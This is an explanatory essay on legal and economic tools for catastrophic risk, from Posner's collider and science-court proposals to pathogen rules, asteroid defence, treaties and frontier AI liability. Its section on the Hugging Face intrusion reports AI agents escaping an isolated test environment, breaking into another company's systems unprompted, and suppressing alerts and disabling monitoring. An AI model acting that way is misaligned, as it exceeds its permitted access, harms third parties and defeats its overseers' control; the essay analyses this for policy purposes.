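Posner objected that Brookhaven had chosen the physicists who reviewed its own collider. He thought they all had something to gain from the machine's success, such as prestige and better jobs. He proposed a federal board that could forbid research posing an "undue risk" to human survival, according to a review quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of catastrophe*. Brookhaven also wanted to upgrade the collider to raise its collision rate up to 40-fold. Posner recommended postponing the upgrade while physicists studied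 the danger further, and he hoped neutral experts would weigh the costs and benefits before anyone paid for it.

Posner also wanted a science court. In an ordinary American trial, each side hires and coaches its own experts, and a judge and jury with no scientific training decide whom to believe. Posner's court would have no jury. A judge with some competence in the relevant science would discuss the evidence at a round table with scientists chosen by a neutral procedure. Judges would volunteer for these cases, and lawyers could ask to have their cases heard there.

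Other lawyers would need to know more science too. In *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, Posner takes as his model antitrust lawyers, few of whom are economists but who know enough economics to work with them. He suggests that law students might have to show proficiency in a natural science. Stone points out that Posner had earlier wanted to shorten law school to two years, and that he never compared the costs and benefits of the new requirement.

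Two of the proposed institutions were international. An environmental agency under the United Nations would enforce limits on greenhouse gases, because each country gains by leaving the cuts to others. Posner combined this with a tax on emissions. Companies can't cut emissions much at short notice, so at first they would mostly pay the tax, but it would give them a strong reason to develop cleaner technology. Parson supports the tax but complains that Posner doesn't say how high it should be. The other agency, for biological weapons, would set security standards for laboratories, keep dangerous people away from lethal pathogens and regulate the publication of risky research. Posner thought one country acting alone would achieve little, since the research could move abroad.

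Stone doubted that an environmental agency could make the United States obey. He put more hope in California's emission limits for cars, because manufacturers might prefer to build one model for every market. He was partly right, as federal regulators adopted similar limits nationwide in 2010. But in 2025 Congress revoked the permission California needed for some of its later rules, so a standard that spreads this way can also be withdrawn.

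### Security, liberty and the rule of experts

WBUR's *Preparing for Catastrophe* (2005) described Posner as open to restricting what foreign students may study and to torturing terrorists. In Stone's milder account of his views on foreign students, Posner thought a complete ban would damage American universities and send the students elsewhere, and that existing limits on access to the most lethal pathogens were enough. He went further on policing and was willing to consider punishing terrorists' families, since someone ready to die may still care what happens to relatives.

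Posner's best argument was that modest restrictions now could prevent harsher ones later. Before the attacks of September 2001, the American Civil Liberties Union had opposed screening airline passengers who had travelled to countries that sponsored terrorism. Posner thought such screening might conceivably have prevented the attacks and the much broader restrictions that followed.

Parson accepts that a catastrophic attack would probably reduce people's freedom more than anything Posner proposed. He objects that Posner examined only the failings of civil libertarians. They may underrate the danger, but security officials have not shown that they can be trusted to restrict freedom as little as possible. Part of the debate would also have to take place in secret, because it depends on how well particular measures work against terrorists. Parson sees no obvious way to design a process that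 the public could trust without observing it.

The reviewer quoted by Marginal Revolution accuses Posner of being "addicted to the rule of experts", and argues that people can settle disagreements about risk only through politics and that few of his proposals could pass in America. The blog's writer was more sympathetic to Posner's view that societies spend too little on preventing large catastrophes. Mises Daily objects that all his remedies give the state more power, even though governments killed at least 170 million of their own people in the twentieth century.

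The criticism that Posner's board would be technocratic is partly fair. A panel of physicists can estimate the chance that a collider will destroy the Earth, but has no special authority on whether a chance of 1 in 50 million is acceptable. The board would have decided both questions. But leaving everything to politics is also a problem, because voters and legislators need an estimate that doesn't come from the laboratory asking for the money.

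### The collider lawsuits

In 2008, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider asked several courts to stop it because they feared it would create a black hole and swallow the Earth. CERN, the European laboratory that built the collider, lies on the border between France and Switzerland, and treaties with both countries protect it from legal proceedings. Physics World reported that a Swiss court dismissed one suit for this reason. The European Court of Human Rights sent a short email refusing to intervene and gave no reasons.

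Two other opponents, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, sued in Hawaii without a lawyer. They named as defendants CERN, the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and Fermilab, an American physics laboratory. *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World* explains that they concentrated on the American parties, which had paid for part of the project, because they didn't know whether CERN would appear in court. They argued that American law required the government to study the project's environmental effects first. Judge Helen Gillmor took the case seriously and wrote that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists". But she ruled that the government's share in the project was too small for that law to apply, and suggested that the plaintiffs turn to politics. A victory would only have delayed American participation until officials had written a report.

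MIT Technology Review's *The Case of the Collider and the Great Black Hole* (2010) stresses that the collider lawsuits failed over jurisdiction, not over science or safety. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Eric Johnson, an American law professor, asked what a judge should do if such a case got past jurisdiction.

He thought one could. CERN has no immunity in American courts, and it relied on computers in Illinois and other states to analyze its data, which would probably give those states' courts jurisdiction. The plaintiffs would then need a legal ground for an injunction, a court order to stop the machine. There was no safety code for colliders that CERN could have broken. Courts rarely forbid an activity just because it is careless, since careless behaviour often harms nobody.

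Johnson found a precedent in a Kentucky case from 1946. A coal company was removing the pillars that held up its mine, and a railway company feared that the mountainside would slide onto its track. The trial judge refused to intervene because a landslide was unlikely to hit a train. The appeal court overruled him, writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

Taken literally, that sentence would prohibit almost everything, including running the trains. It is also hard to apply to a collider because the possible loss is so large. At $7 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $56 quadrillion. Leaving aside the value of the research, scrapping a $10 billion machine would be worthwhile if it removed a risk of that loss greater than about 1 in 5.6 million, so a judge who gave any credence to the plaintiffs' experts would have to stop the machine.

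American courts can issue a temporary injunction if the plaintiffs raise serious questions and would suffer much more from a refusal than the defendant would from a delay. If the feared harm is the end of the world, the plaintiffs easily meet the second condition, so the case depends on whether their questions are serious. The judge may have only days to decide this, and the physics is hard to follow even for physicists in other fields.

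Johnson shows that the usual tests for expert evidence don't help much. Judges ask whether a theory can be tested, but the only conclusive test of the plaintiffs' theory would be the destruction of the planet. Judges also look for bias, but every expert in this case fears for either their career or the planet. Posner's science court would have the same problem, because a neutral procedure doesn't help if hardly any particle physicists are neutral.

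### What a judge can examine without the physics

In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Johnson argues that courts "can and must" evaluate such risks, and proposes that they do so by qualitative reasoning. Judges can examine how a laboratory reached its conclusion even if they can't check its equations.

His account of the Brookhaven dispute contains several facts that a judge could use in this way. The mistakes Kent found in both safety papers made the danger look smaller. The CERN physicists who declared Brookhaven's machine safe were planning a collider that might carry the same risk. Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist, complained in 2000 that many of his colleagues seemed to care more about public relations than complete objectivity. A senior CERN physicist later said that most of the governments funding the laboratory were waiting for a chance to close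 it.

Johnson's approach works best for deciding who should check the science. The concerns it raises do not make a black hole more likely, but they give a judge reason to trust the laboratory's reassurances less and to order an independent review, which would cost far less than closing the machine.

The plaintiffs' reasoning needs similar scrutiny. In 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint about the collider and held that a plaintiff must plausibly explain how a feared disaster could happen, however large it would be. General distrust of physics was not enough. This rule prevents plaintiffs from winning every case merely by imagining an enormous loss, but it gives courts little help when a qualified scientist offers a plausible explanation.

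### Oversight of pathogen research

Posner worried more about biology than physics, because a dangerous experiment can be cheap and its published results can help an attacker. In his main example, which Stone describes, Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice accidentally created a lethal mouse virus. A team at St. Louis University then made an even deadlier version, and both groups published their results.

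A similar dispute about human disease began in 2011, when two teams altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. The research might show health officials which mutations to watch for, but it might also cause a pandemic. An American advisory board first asked the journals to leave out key details, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012.

Scientists disagreed enormously about the risk of an accident. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year of such work in one laboratory had a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret experiments, replied that an infection from his laboratory would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years.

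Fouchier's risk estimate is so small that, as with the colliders, the chance of a flaw in the argument matters more. If there is a 1% chance that his argument is flawed, and the risk in that case is 1 in 10,000 per year, the total risk is about 1 in a million per year. If the pandemic would kill 10 million people, the expected loss is 10 deaths a year for each laboratory, and the research would have to be valuable enough to justify that.

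The US government has mostly controlled such research through its grants. It stopped funding certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS in 2014 and resumed in 2017 under a new review system. The funding agency decided which projects to send for review, so the system had the same weakness as Brookhaven's choice of its own reviewers. In 2024 the White House issued a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

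President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before. It suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful in certain ways, until officials had written a stricter policy. It also ended funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries where the administration considered research poorly supervised. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal research grants for up to five years.

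The order gave officials 120 days to replace the 2024 policy, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement, and researchers had to guess which experiments the government would allow. Meanwhile, the National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. A broad definition of risky research covers ordinary medical studies, while a narrow one lets scientists avoid review by describing their work differently.

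Control through grants also doesn't cover researchers who don't need a grant. The order called for a strategy on privately funded research, but said this might require new legislation. Posner's board would have been able to forbid an experiment regardless of who paid for it.

### Planetary defence

Governments have followed Posner's advice most closely on asteroids. When he wrote, NASA spent about $4 million a year on planetary defence. By the mid-2020s, it was spending more than $200 million a year. Astronomers have found about 95% of the nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and none of those found is likely to hit the Earth in the next century.

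By Posner's figures, the expected loss from large asteroids was about $12 billion a year. If the 5% not yet found are as dangerous as the others once seemed, about $600 million of that remains. The telescopes showed that the danger over the next hundred years was smaller than the long-run average, and would have given warning if it had been larger, but they did not by themselves make the Earth safer.

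The search for smaller asteroids is behind schedule. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020. By 2025 astronomers had found a little under half of an estimated 25,000. NASA is building an infrared space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to find most of the rest, and plans to launch it in 2027.

Mises Daily had predicted that private donors would pay for such work if governments stayed out of it. The B612 Foundation, an American charity, tried to raise about $450 million for its own telescope to search for asteroids. It fell far short and gave up the project, as one would expect with a public good.

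Posner correctly predicted that free-riding would not stop the United States from pursuing asteroid defence. He reasoned that a defence system might cost only a few billion dollars and that other countries might help to pay for it. On 26 September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The mission cost about $325 million. The impact shortened the asteroid's orbital period by about 33 minutes, and NASA would have counted a change of 73 seconds as a success. Rock thrown off by the crash pushed the asteroid more than the spacecraft did.

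DART changed the asteroid's speed by only about 2.7 millimetres per second, but a small push can be enough if it comes early. Ignoring the details of orbits, the distance by which an asteroid misses its old path is

change in speed × time before impact.

Moving an asteroid off course by the Earth's radius of 6,400 km requires changing its velocity by about 2 centimetres per second with ten years' warning, or 20 centimetres per second with one year's. An early push also avoids the need for nuclear explosives, which Posner feared might break an asteroid into many pieces that could still hit populated areas.

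The warning system had its first serious test in 2025. On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile detected 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide that could have destroyed a city. Its estimated chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1% in late January, which led an international network of astronomers to issue its first formal warning. The estimate reached 3.1% on 18 February, then fell almost to zero within a week.

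Such a rise and fall is normal. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross somewhere along a line a million kilometres long, and that the Earth covers 12,700 km of it. The chance of a hit is about 1.3%. If better measurements shorten the line to 400,000 km and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%. One more measurement may then show that the asteroid will miss. Officials would be wrong to ignore the first warning about an asteroid because warnings about others came to nothing, since the system is working as it should. Less reassuringly, astronomers did not discover 2024 YR4 until two days after it had passed closest to the Earth.

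### The US catastrophic-risk statute

By 2016 NASA had an office for asteroids, but no American agency was responsible for comparing the risk from asteroids with the risks from pandemics, nuclear war or AI. Congress addressed this in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law in December 2022 as part of a defence bill. The act defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide. It required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess such risks over the next thirty years, report within one year and repeat the assessment every ten years. They also had to include a civilian protection strategy in the government's emergency plans and test it in an exercise.

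The research institute RAND carried out the assessment and published it in October 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. It covered asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, severe climate change and AI. RAND found that the overall risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing over the next decade, mainly because of human activity. It treated AI both as a danger in itself and as something that could make the other dangers worse.

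RAND did not combine the hazards into a single probability, which was sensible because some of the estimates are so poor. But this means Congress can't use the assessment to decide whether the next billion dollars should go to telescopes or vaccines. A ten-year interval suits supervolcanoes much better than AI, whose abilities can change greatly in one year.

The act created no new regulator and gave nobody the power to stop a dangerous activity. Its emergency strategy also depends on FEMA, which Trump said in June 2025 he wanted to begin phasing out after that year's hurricane season. The legal duty to plan will achieve little if FEMA loses the staff to carry it out.

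### Why countries underprovide prevention

The United States paid for DART by itself, but few global hazards are so cheap to reduce. Suppose two countries face the same danger, and each can take a precaution that costs it 6 and is worth 4 to each country. The table shows each country's net gain.

| | B takes the precaution | B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A takes the precaution | A gains 2, B gains 2 | A loses 2, B gains 4 |
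| A does nothing | A gains 4, B loses 2 | Neither gains anything |

Countries A and B are each better off by 2 if they do nothing, whatever the other does. Both therefore do nothing, although both would gain from acting together. If the precaution cost only 3, each country would gain by taking it alone. The United States is roughly in this position with asteroids.

A treaty can solve the problem only if each side can tell whether the other is complying. Suppose a country caught breaking the treaty loses 5, for example through trade sanctions. If the chance of being caught is q, cheating on an honest partner is worth 4 − 5q, while complying is worth 2. Cheating has no advantage once q reaches 40%.

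Honest countries need verification too. If A complies but thinks there is a chance c that B is secretly cheating, A expects

2(1 − c) − 2c = 2 − 4c,

so the treaty is worth joining only if c is below 50%. Inspections that never catch anyone can still be useful, because they persuade each side that the other is keeping its promise.

### The ozone and biological-weapons agreements

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations has joined it. Countries have since phased out about 99% of these chemicals. Conditions were favourable because a few companies made most of the chemicals and were developing substitutes. American officials had also estimated that the cuts would be worth far more to the United States than they cost, even if no other country followed.

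The treaty improved the incentives further. Members may not trade in the chemicals with non-members, and a fund pays poorer members' costs. In the example above, a country that does nothing while the other acts gains 4. A trade penalty of 3 would reduce that gain to 1, which is less than the 2 from joining in.

Scientists can also detect cheating from a distance. In 2018 they reported that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

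The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It came into force in 1975 without a system of inspection. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

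Inspection is harder here because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, and a small laboratory leaves no trace in the atmosphere. Companies also fear that inspectors would learn their trade secrets. The United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001, partly because it thought cheats could evade detection. In September 2025 Trump told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with the help of AI. A stronger legal mandate would not have made hidden laboratories easier to find, so Posner's proposed agency would have faced the same difficulty.

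### Coordination on AI

The main drawback of caution for a company or country developing AI may be that a less careful rival gets ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's head Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments then cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

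Starting with evaluators makes sense if companies hesitate to slow down because they don't trust one another. In the treaty example, evaluators lower c, the chance that a partner is secretly cheating. But they don't remove the gain from racing ahead, and a company that has promised only to admit observers can still go as fast as it likes. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

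The United States and China have taken a smaller step. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

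An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding without limiting anyone's AI. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into Chinese computers, the Chinese government might mistake it for an attack by the US government. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, for similar reasons. Both sides can benefit from such a channel without trusting each other much, so it needs little verification.

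A treaty that limited the most powerful AI systems would be hard to verify. Training them takes large data centres, which are visible to satellites and use a great deal of electricity. But a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is used to train a dangerous new model or to run an existing one for customers, just as a fermenter can be used to make vaccines or weapons. To tell the difference, inspectors would need records of what the chips had computed, which governments might regard as military secrets. Better methods may also let developers train an equally capable model with fewer chips, at sites small enough to escape notice.

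## Combining the instruments, with frontier AI as the case

No single instrument works for every hazard, so governments have to combine instruments, and the best combination depends on the hazard. Liability stops deterring a company once the harm exceeds what the company can pay, insurers can't cover the largest losses, regulators often know less than the companies they oversee, and treaties need verification.

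### Shavell's four tests

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell proposed four tests for choosing between liability and regulation:

- Who knows more about the risk? If companies know more than regulators, they are better placed to choose precautions, which favours liability.
- Can the injurer pay? If it can't, liability deters too little, which favours regulation.
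- Would the victims sue? They may not know who harmed them, or each may have lost too little to bother. This also favours regulation.
- Which costs less to run? Usually liability, because courts act only after an accident, while regulators have to inspect careful companies too.

Suppose two companies each own a chemical plant with a 2 in 1,000 chance of exploding each year. One plant is in a city, where an explosion would cost $2 billion, and the other is in the countryside, where it would cost $200 million. A precaution that costs $1 million a year at each plant halves the chance of an explosion. It prevents $2 million of expected harm a year in the city but only $200,000 in the countryside, so it is worth taking only at the city plant.

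Owners who are strictly liable and can pay the damages will reach this result by themselves. A regulator who can't tell the plants apart must require the precaution at both or at neither. The table compares the yearly net gain from liability with that from a rule covering both plants.

| Situation | Liability | Rule for both plants |
|---|---|---|
| Owners can pay and victims always sue | $1 million | $200,000 |
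| The city owner has only $500 million | 0 | $200,000 |
| The city plant's victims would sue one time in three | 0 | $200,000 |
| As in the first row, but inspections cost $150,000 per plant | $1 million | Loss of $100,000 |

The precaution saves the city owner only $500,000 a year in expected damages in the second row and about $670,000 in the third, so the owner refuses to buy it in both cases and the crude rule is better than liability.

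Shavell concluded that dangerous activities often need both liability and regulation. When liability provides some deterrence, a regulator can set a lower minimum standard and leave companies to add precautions that only they know about.

### Matching instruments to hazards

Shavell's tests assume that somebody caused the harm and somebody else suffered it. *Addressing catastrophic risks* covers more kinds of hazard, and first separates catastrophes caused by nature from those caused by people. These categories overlap, because natural disasters usually do their worst damage where people have built in dangerous places or removed natural defences.

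Catastrophes that people cause can be further divided by whom they harm. An oil spill is an external catastrophe, because the driller harms others. In a commons catastrophe, a group damages something that all its members share, as when farmers overgraze a common pasture or most of humanity adds to climate change.

Commons problems are much easier to solve when the parties are equal. Farmers with similar flocks can agree on the same limit for everyone. Viscusi and Zeckhauser contrast these farmers with two chemical companies that pollute a lake they both need. The older and larger company proposes that they reduce their total pollution by 20%. The newer company replies that the older one caused most of the build-up, so the older one should cut its pollution by 40% and the newer one should cut nothing. Both arguments are reasonable, and the lake may be damaged beyond repair before the companies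 agree.

The next table summarizes the paper's advice. Private bargains here include deals in which people at risk pay a company to stop, or the company pays them to accept the danger.

| | Harm from nature | Harm that people do to others | Harm that a group does to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets and private bargains | Some use, but losses are too large and too closely correlated for insurers | Some use, but bargaining is difficult | Useful, through information, insurance and self-protection |
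| Liability | No use | Useful up to what the injurer can pay | Rarely useful, except between unequal parties |
| Regulation, laws and taxes | Warnings, compulsory or subsidised insurance, disaster relief | Many forms of regulation, plus a tax on the largest losses | Useful, but unequal parties may block it |

Viscusi and Zeckhauser write that for each type of catastrophe, at least one of the three institutions has no significant role. Their own table contradicts this, because all three have a role in harm that people do to others, the type closest to an accident caused by an AI developer.

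### How instruments help or weaken one another

One instrument can cancel the effect of another. Suppose the city plant has the required precaution, and its owner knows of another that costs $300,000 a year and halves the remaining risk. The extra precaution would prevent another $1 million of expected harm, so an owner who is liable for that harm buys it. If the law treats compliance with regulations as a complete defence, the owner would owe no damages even without the extra precaution, and so doesn't buy it.

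Liability must be combined with insurance when the injurer has too few assets to cover the damages. If the law makes the owner with $500 million carry another $1.5 billion of cover, the original precaution saves the owner $500,000 in expected damages and up to $1.5 million in premiums. The owner then pays for the precaution, provided the insurer notices the improvement and lowers the premium.

Insurance also depends on liability, because a liability insurer bases its premium on the damages it expects to pay and ignores other harm. If victims would win only one case in four, the total saving falls from $2 million to $500,000, and the owner again refuses the precaution.

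A free government backstop can have the same effect. If the state promises to pay all claims above $500 million, the owner behaves as though the largest possible loss were $500 million. Even an unofficial expectation of rescue can do this, an effect Trout calls "charity hazard". The government can avoid the problem by charging a fee based on risk, or by helping victims without releasing the company from what it owes.

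### California's private AI auditors

California had to decide whether approval by a private auditor should protect an AI developer in court. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on such auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026.

Early versions of SB 813 included a compliance defence. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models and applications. At first, a developer sued over an injury or property damage could have defeated the claim by showing that one of these bodies had certified the model. Legislators later weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the victim could rebut. This would have protected developers much less, since someone suing for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway. The final law contains neither provision.

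It also no longer provides for certifying models. Instead, a state agency will approve independent verification organisations, which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for approval. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organisations may charge the companies they assess a normal fee, but not one that depends on the result. They must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on their methods and on funding changes that could affect their independence. The law doesn't require them to publish their findings on any particular model.

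The framework is voluntary, so no developer has to hire one of these organisations (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's chosen standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can cite the audit as evidence of care, but the victim can still argue that the auditor missed something. Failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself make a developer liable.

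AB 1405 regulates audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct them. The bill forbids auditors to assess their own work or to seek a job with the company during the audit (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Their report, which goes to the company and not to the public, must list any gaps in the evidence or access they had. The bill has no provisions on lawsuits.

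These laws preserve the deterrent effect of liability but give developers little reason to order an audit. A careless developer has a reason to avoid one, since a critical report could help someone suing it. Insurers could change this by refusing to cover developers who haven't been audited.

### Frontier AI under the tests

Weil (2024) notes in *The limits of liability* that most of the risk of a serious AI accident falls on people who did not create it and have no choice about bearing it. Only a few companies train the most powerful models, so a government can identify the responsible parties in advance, as it can with oil wells.

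Shavell's tests give mixed results. Developers know far more than officials about their own systems, which favours liability, but they may be no better at estimating the chance of catastrophe. They could pay for small accidents but not for the largest. Victims will probably sue over obvious damage, but some harms, such as election interference, are unlikely to lead to a claim. Regulation would be relatively cheap to administer because there are few frontier developers to inspect.

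Safety research raises another problem, because it is a public good. Suppose a research project costs $100 million and would reduce each of five developers' expected damages by $30 million. The project is worth $150 million to them together, but none will pay for it alone. Strict liability doesn't solve this, because the $30 million already includes all the damages each would avoid. Weil suggests prizes and public subsidies.

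Competition can also make a fully liable developer careless. Suppose an extra month of testing would reduce its expected damages by $200 million but cost it $500 million in business lost to rivals. The developer would skip the testing, even though much of the $500 million would be a gain to rivals and not a loss to society. If every developer had to do the extra month of testing, none would lose business to the others and the testing would be worthwhile.

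Developers could in theory agree on such a rule themselves, but like the companies on the lake, they are unequal. The leader may want everyone to slow down by the same amount, while a follower may want the leader to stop until the follower catches up. A common national rule would settle this dispute only among the companies it binds, and development could move abroad.

### Three losses: $100 million, $100 billion and extinction

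Suppose a developer could pay up to $20 billion from its assets and insurance combined, and that a precaution would lower the chance of an accident by 1 in 1,000. The table compares the precaution's value to society with the expected damages it saves the developer, assuming victims always sue and win. The figure for extinction counts $7 million for each of 8 billion people.

| Loss | Value to society | Developer's saving |
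|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $20 million |
| Extinction | $56 trillion | 0 |

An AI agent might cause a $100 million loss by corrupting the records of several hundred businesses. Liability gives the developer the right incentive if those businesses can trace the damage and win in court. Insurance spreads the cost, and the insurer may demand better precautions. Regulators can help victims find out what happened by requiring companies to keep records and report accidents.

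For a $100 billion disaster, liability and insurance still affect behaviour but provide only a fifth of the right incentive. A tax on the risk of losses above $20 billion could supply the rest if officials could estimate the probability. A mutual insurer could help by giving developers a reason to check a careless member. Standards and licences become more important, because a regulator can enforce them whether or not the developer could pay for the damage.

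The threat of damages cannot deter a developer from risking extinction, because no court would survive to award them. The developer's staff would die too, which gives them some reason to take care, but far too little. If it has 5,000 employees and their lives are worth $7 million each, preventing extinction is worth $35 billion to them, less than a millionth of its value to society. Only measures that apply beforehand can still change behaviour. These include licences, limits on dangerous models, treaties, public research, and charges collected before any catastrophe, such as taxes or punitive damages for a near miss.

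### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of its AI agents in a supposedly isolated environment. Hundreds of them escaped and, without any person directing them to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report that draws on NBC News, says Hugging Face confirmed access to five customer datasets but found its other models, applications and software packages unaffected. The harm was far below catastrophic scale, so the incident tests how the instruments handle a warning.

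Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* points out that a victim in this position may have to notify customers and insurers before it knows whether criminals, a foreign state or an AI laboratory attacked it. If OpenAI had not identified its own agents, Hugging Face might not have known whom to sue.

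Even after it knew, Hugging Face began with a request rather than a lawsuit. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. This is a problem for Weil's punitive damages, which require a victim who sues. Two companies in the same industry may prefer to settle, and then no jury estimates how much worse the accident could have been. However, the prospect of a large award might make victims more willing to sue.

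A public-interest nonprofit did sue, filing a case in California on 29 September (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). On 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued, calling OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from its allegedly risky practices (Associated Press, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

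A public nuisance claim suits catastrophic risk better than an ordinary claim for damages, because the state can ask for safer practices before a larger accident happens. Making a company surrender its profits is a weaker deterrent. If careless testing saves a company $50 million and the state has a one-in-two chance of discovering it, the company expects to give up only $25 million and keep the other $25 million.

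According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had made only 27 of them public. The state also called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*). Earlier incidents could help prove foreseeability, which courts generally require before awarding damages. OpenAI can contest these allegations, but if they are correct, a regulator relying on the company's public statements would have missed about two-thirds of the incidents.

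Insurance had no visible effect. When Rosanes examined the case in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*, nobody had announced a claim, and it was unclear whether Hugging Face's policy would pay. Most cyber policies cover break-ins by an unauthorised person or by malicious code that a person has deployed, and an agent acting without human direction may be neither. The law firm Clyde & Co, in *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), expects legal responsibility to stay with the organisations that develop, deploy or control such systems. If the firm is right, insurers can price that liability, but they still need to write policies that clearly cover it.

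Government action came mostly after the event. Members of a Senate subcommittee sent questions to OpenAI's chief executive in September, as Clough (2026) reported in *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*, and Alabama's attorney general also began looking into it. No American regulator had to approve the test beforehand. In Britain, releasing such a system carelessly may not be a crime, because the computer-crime law dates from 1990. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* describes this as a possible gap in the legislation.

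The quickest changes were voluntary. OpenAI paused training of its latest models for two weeks to secure its research systems, and published a technical account of the incident. It also let two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, and METR accepted no payment from OpenAI. Fear of bad publicity may have helped, since *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) described the affair as costing OpenAI millions.

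But OpenAI decided how long to pause and which incidents to disclose. In early October it reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Better checks after July may have revealed an older weakness, so the report doesn't prove the pause failed. But two weeks were clearly not enough to solve the wider problem. Bonta cited the October disclosure in his lawsuit, which could make other developers more reluctant to publish such findings. METR wants independent investigations to be compulsory, which would make disclosure depend less on a developer's goodwill.

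### Liability first or regulation first?

Weil would make liability the main instrument of AI policy and use other instruments to fill the gaps, while van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung would give regulation the main role.

Weil compares AI with climate change to explain his preference for liability. Officials can measure a factory's carbon emissions but can't trace a particular flood to them, so a tax works better than lawsuits. With AI, he expects the risk to be hard to measure beforehand but an accident to be easier to trace to a particular system. He adds that a developer who expects to pay for accidents will take most of the obviously worthwhile precautions without a rule. Regulators would then mainly be adding precautions of doubtful value, and would sometimes make mistakes. Rules also give companies little reason to look for undiscovered safety methods.

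These arguments are good when a developer can pay for the accident. They are much weaker for a $100 billion loss, because a developer that would pay only a fifth of the damages will refuse even some precautions that are obviously worthwhile, and competition makes this worse. Weil's opponents also worry that courts will adapt too slowly and that overconfident developers will ignore the threat of lawsuits. Weil answers that legislators should set the liability rules in advance and require more insurance for more dangerous models.

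Weil's opponents also suggest the Price-Anderson Act, which caps the nuclear industry's liability, as a possible model. Weil replies that a cap might make sense for reactors, because regulators know how to make them safe. Nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, and he thinks no rules short of a global ban on models above a certain level of capability could ensure it. He concludes that developers must bear the risk of the largest losses. But if no known precaution is adequate, the safe choice may be not to build the system. Liability will lead a developer to that choice only if the developer could pay for most of the possible harm, whereas a regulator could simply refuse permission.

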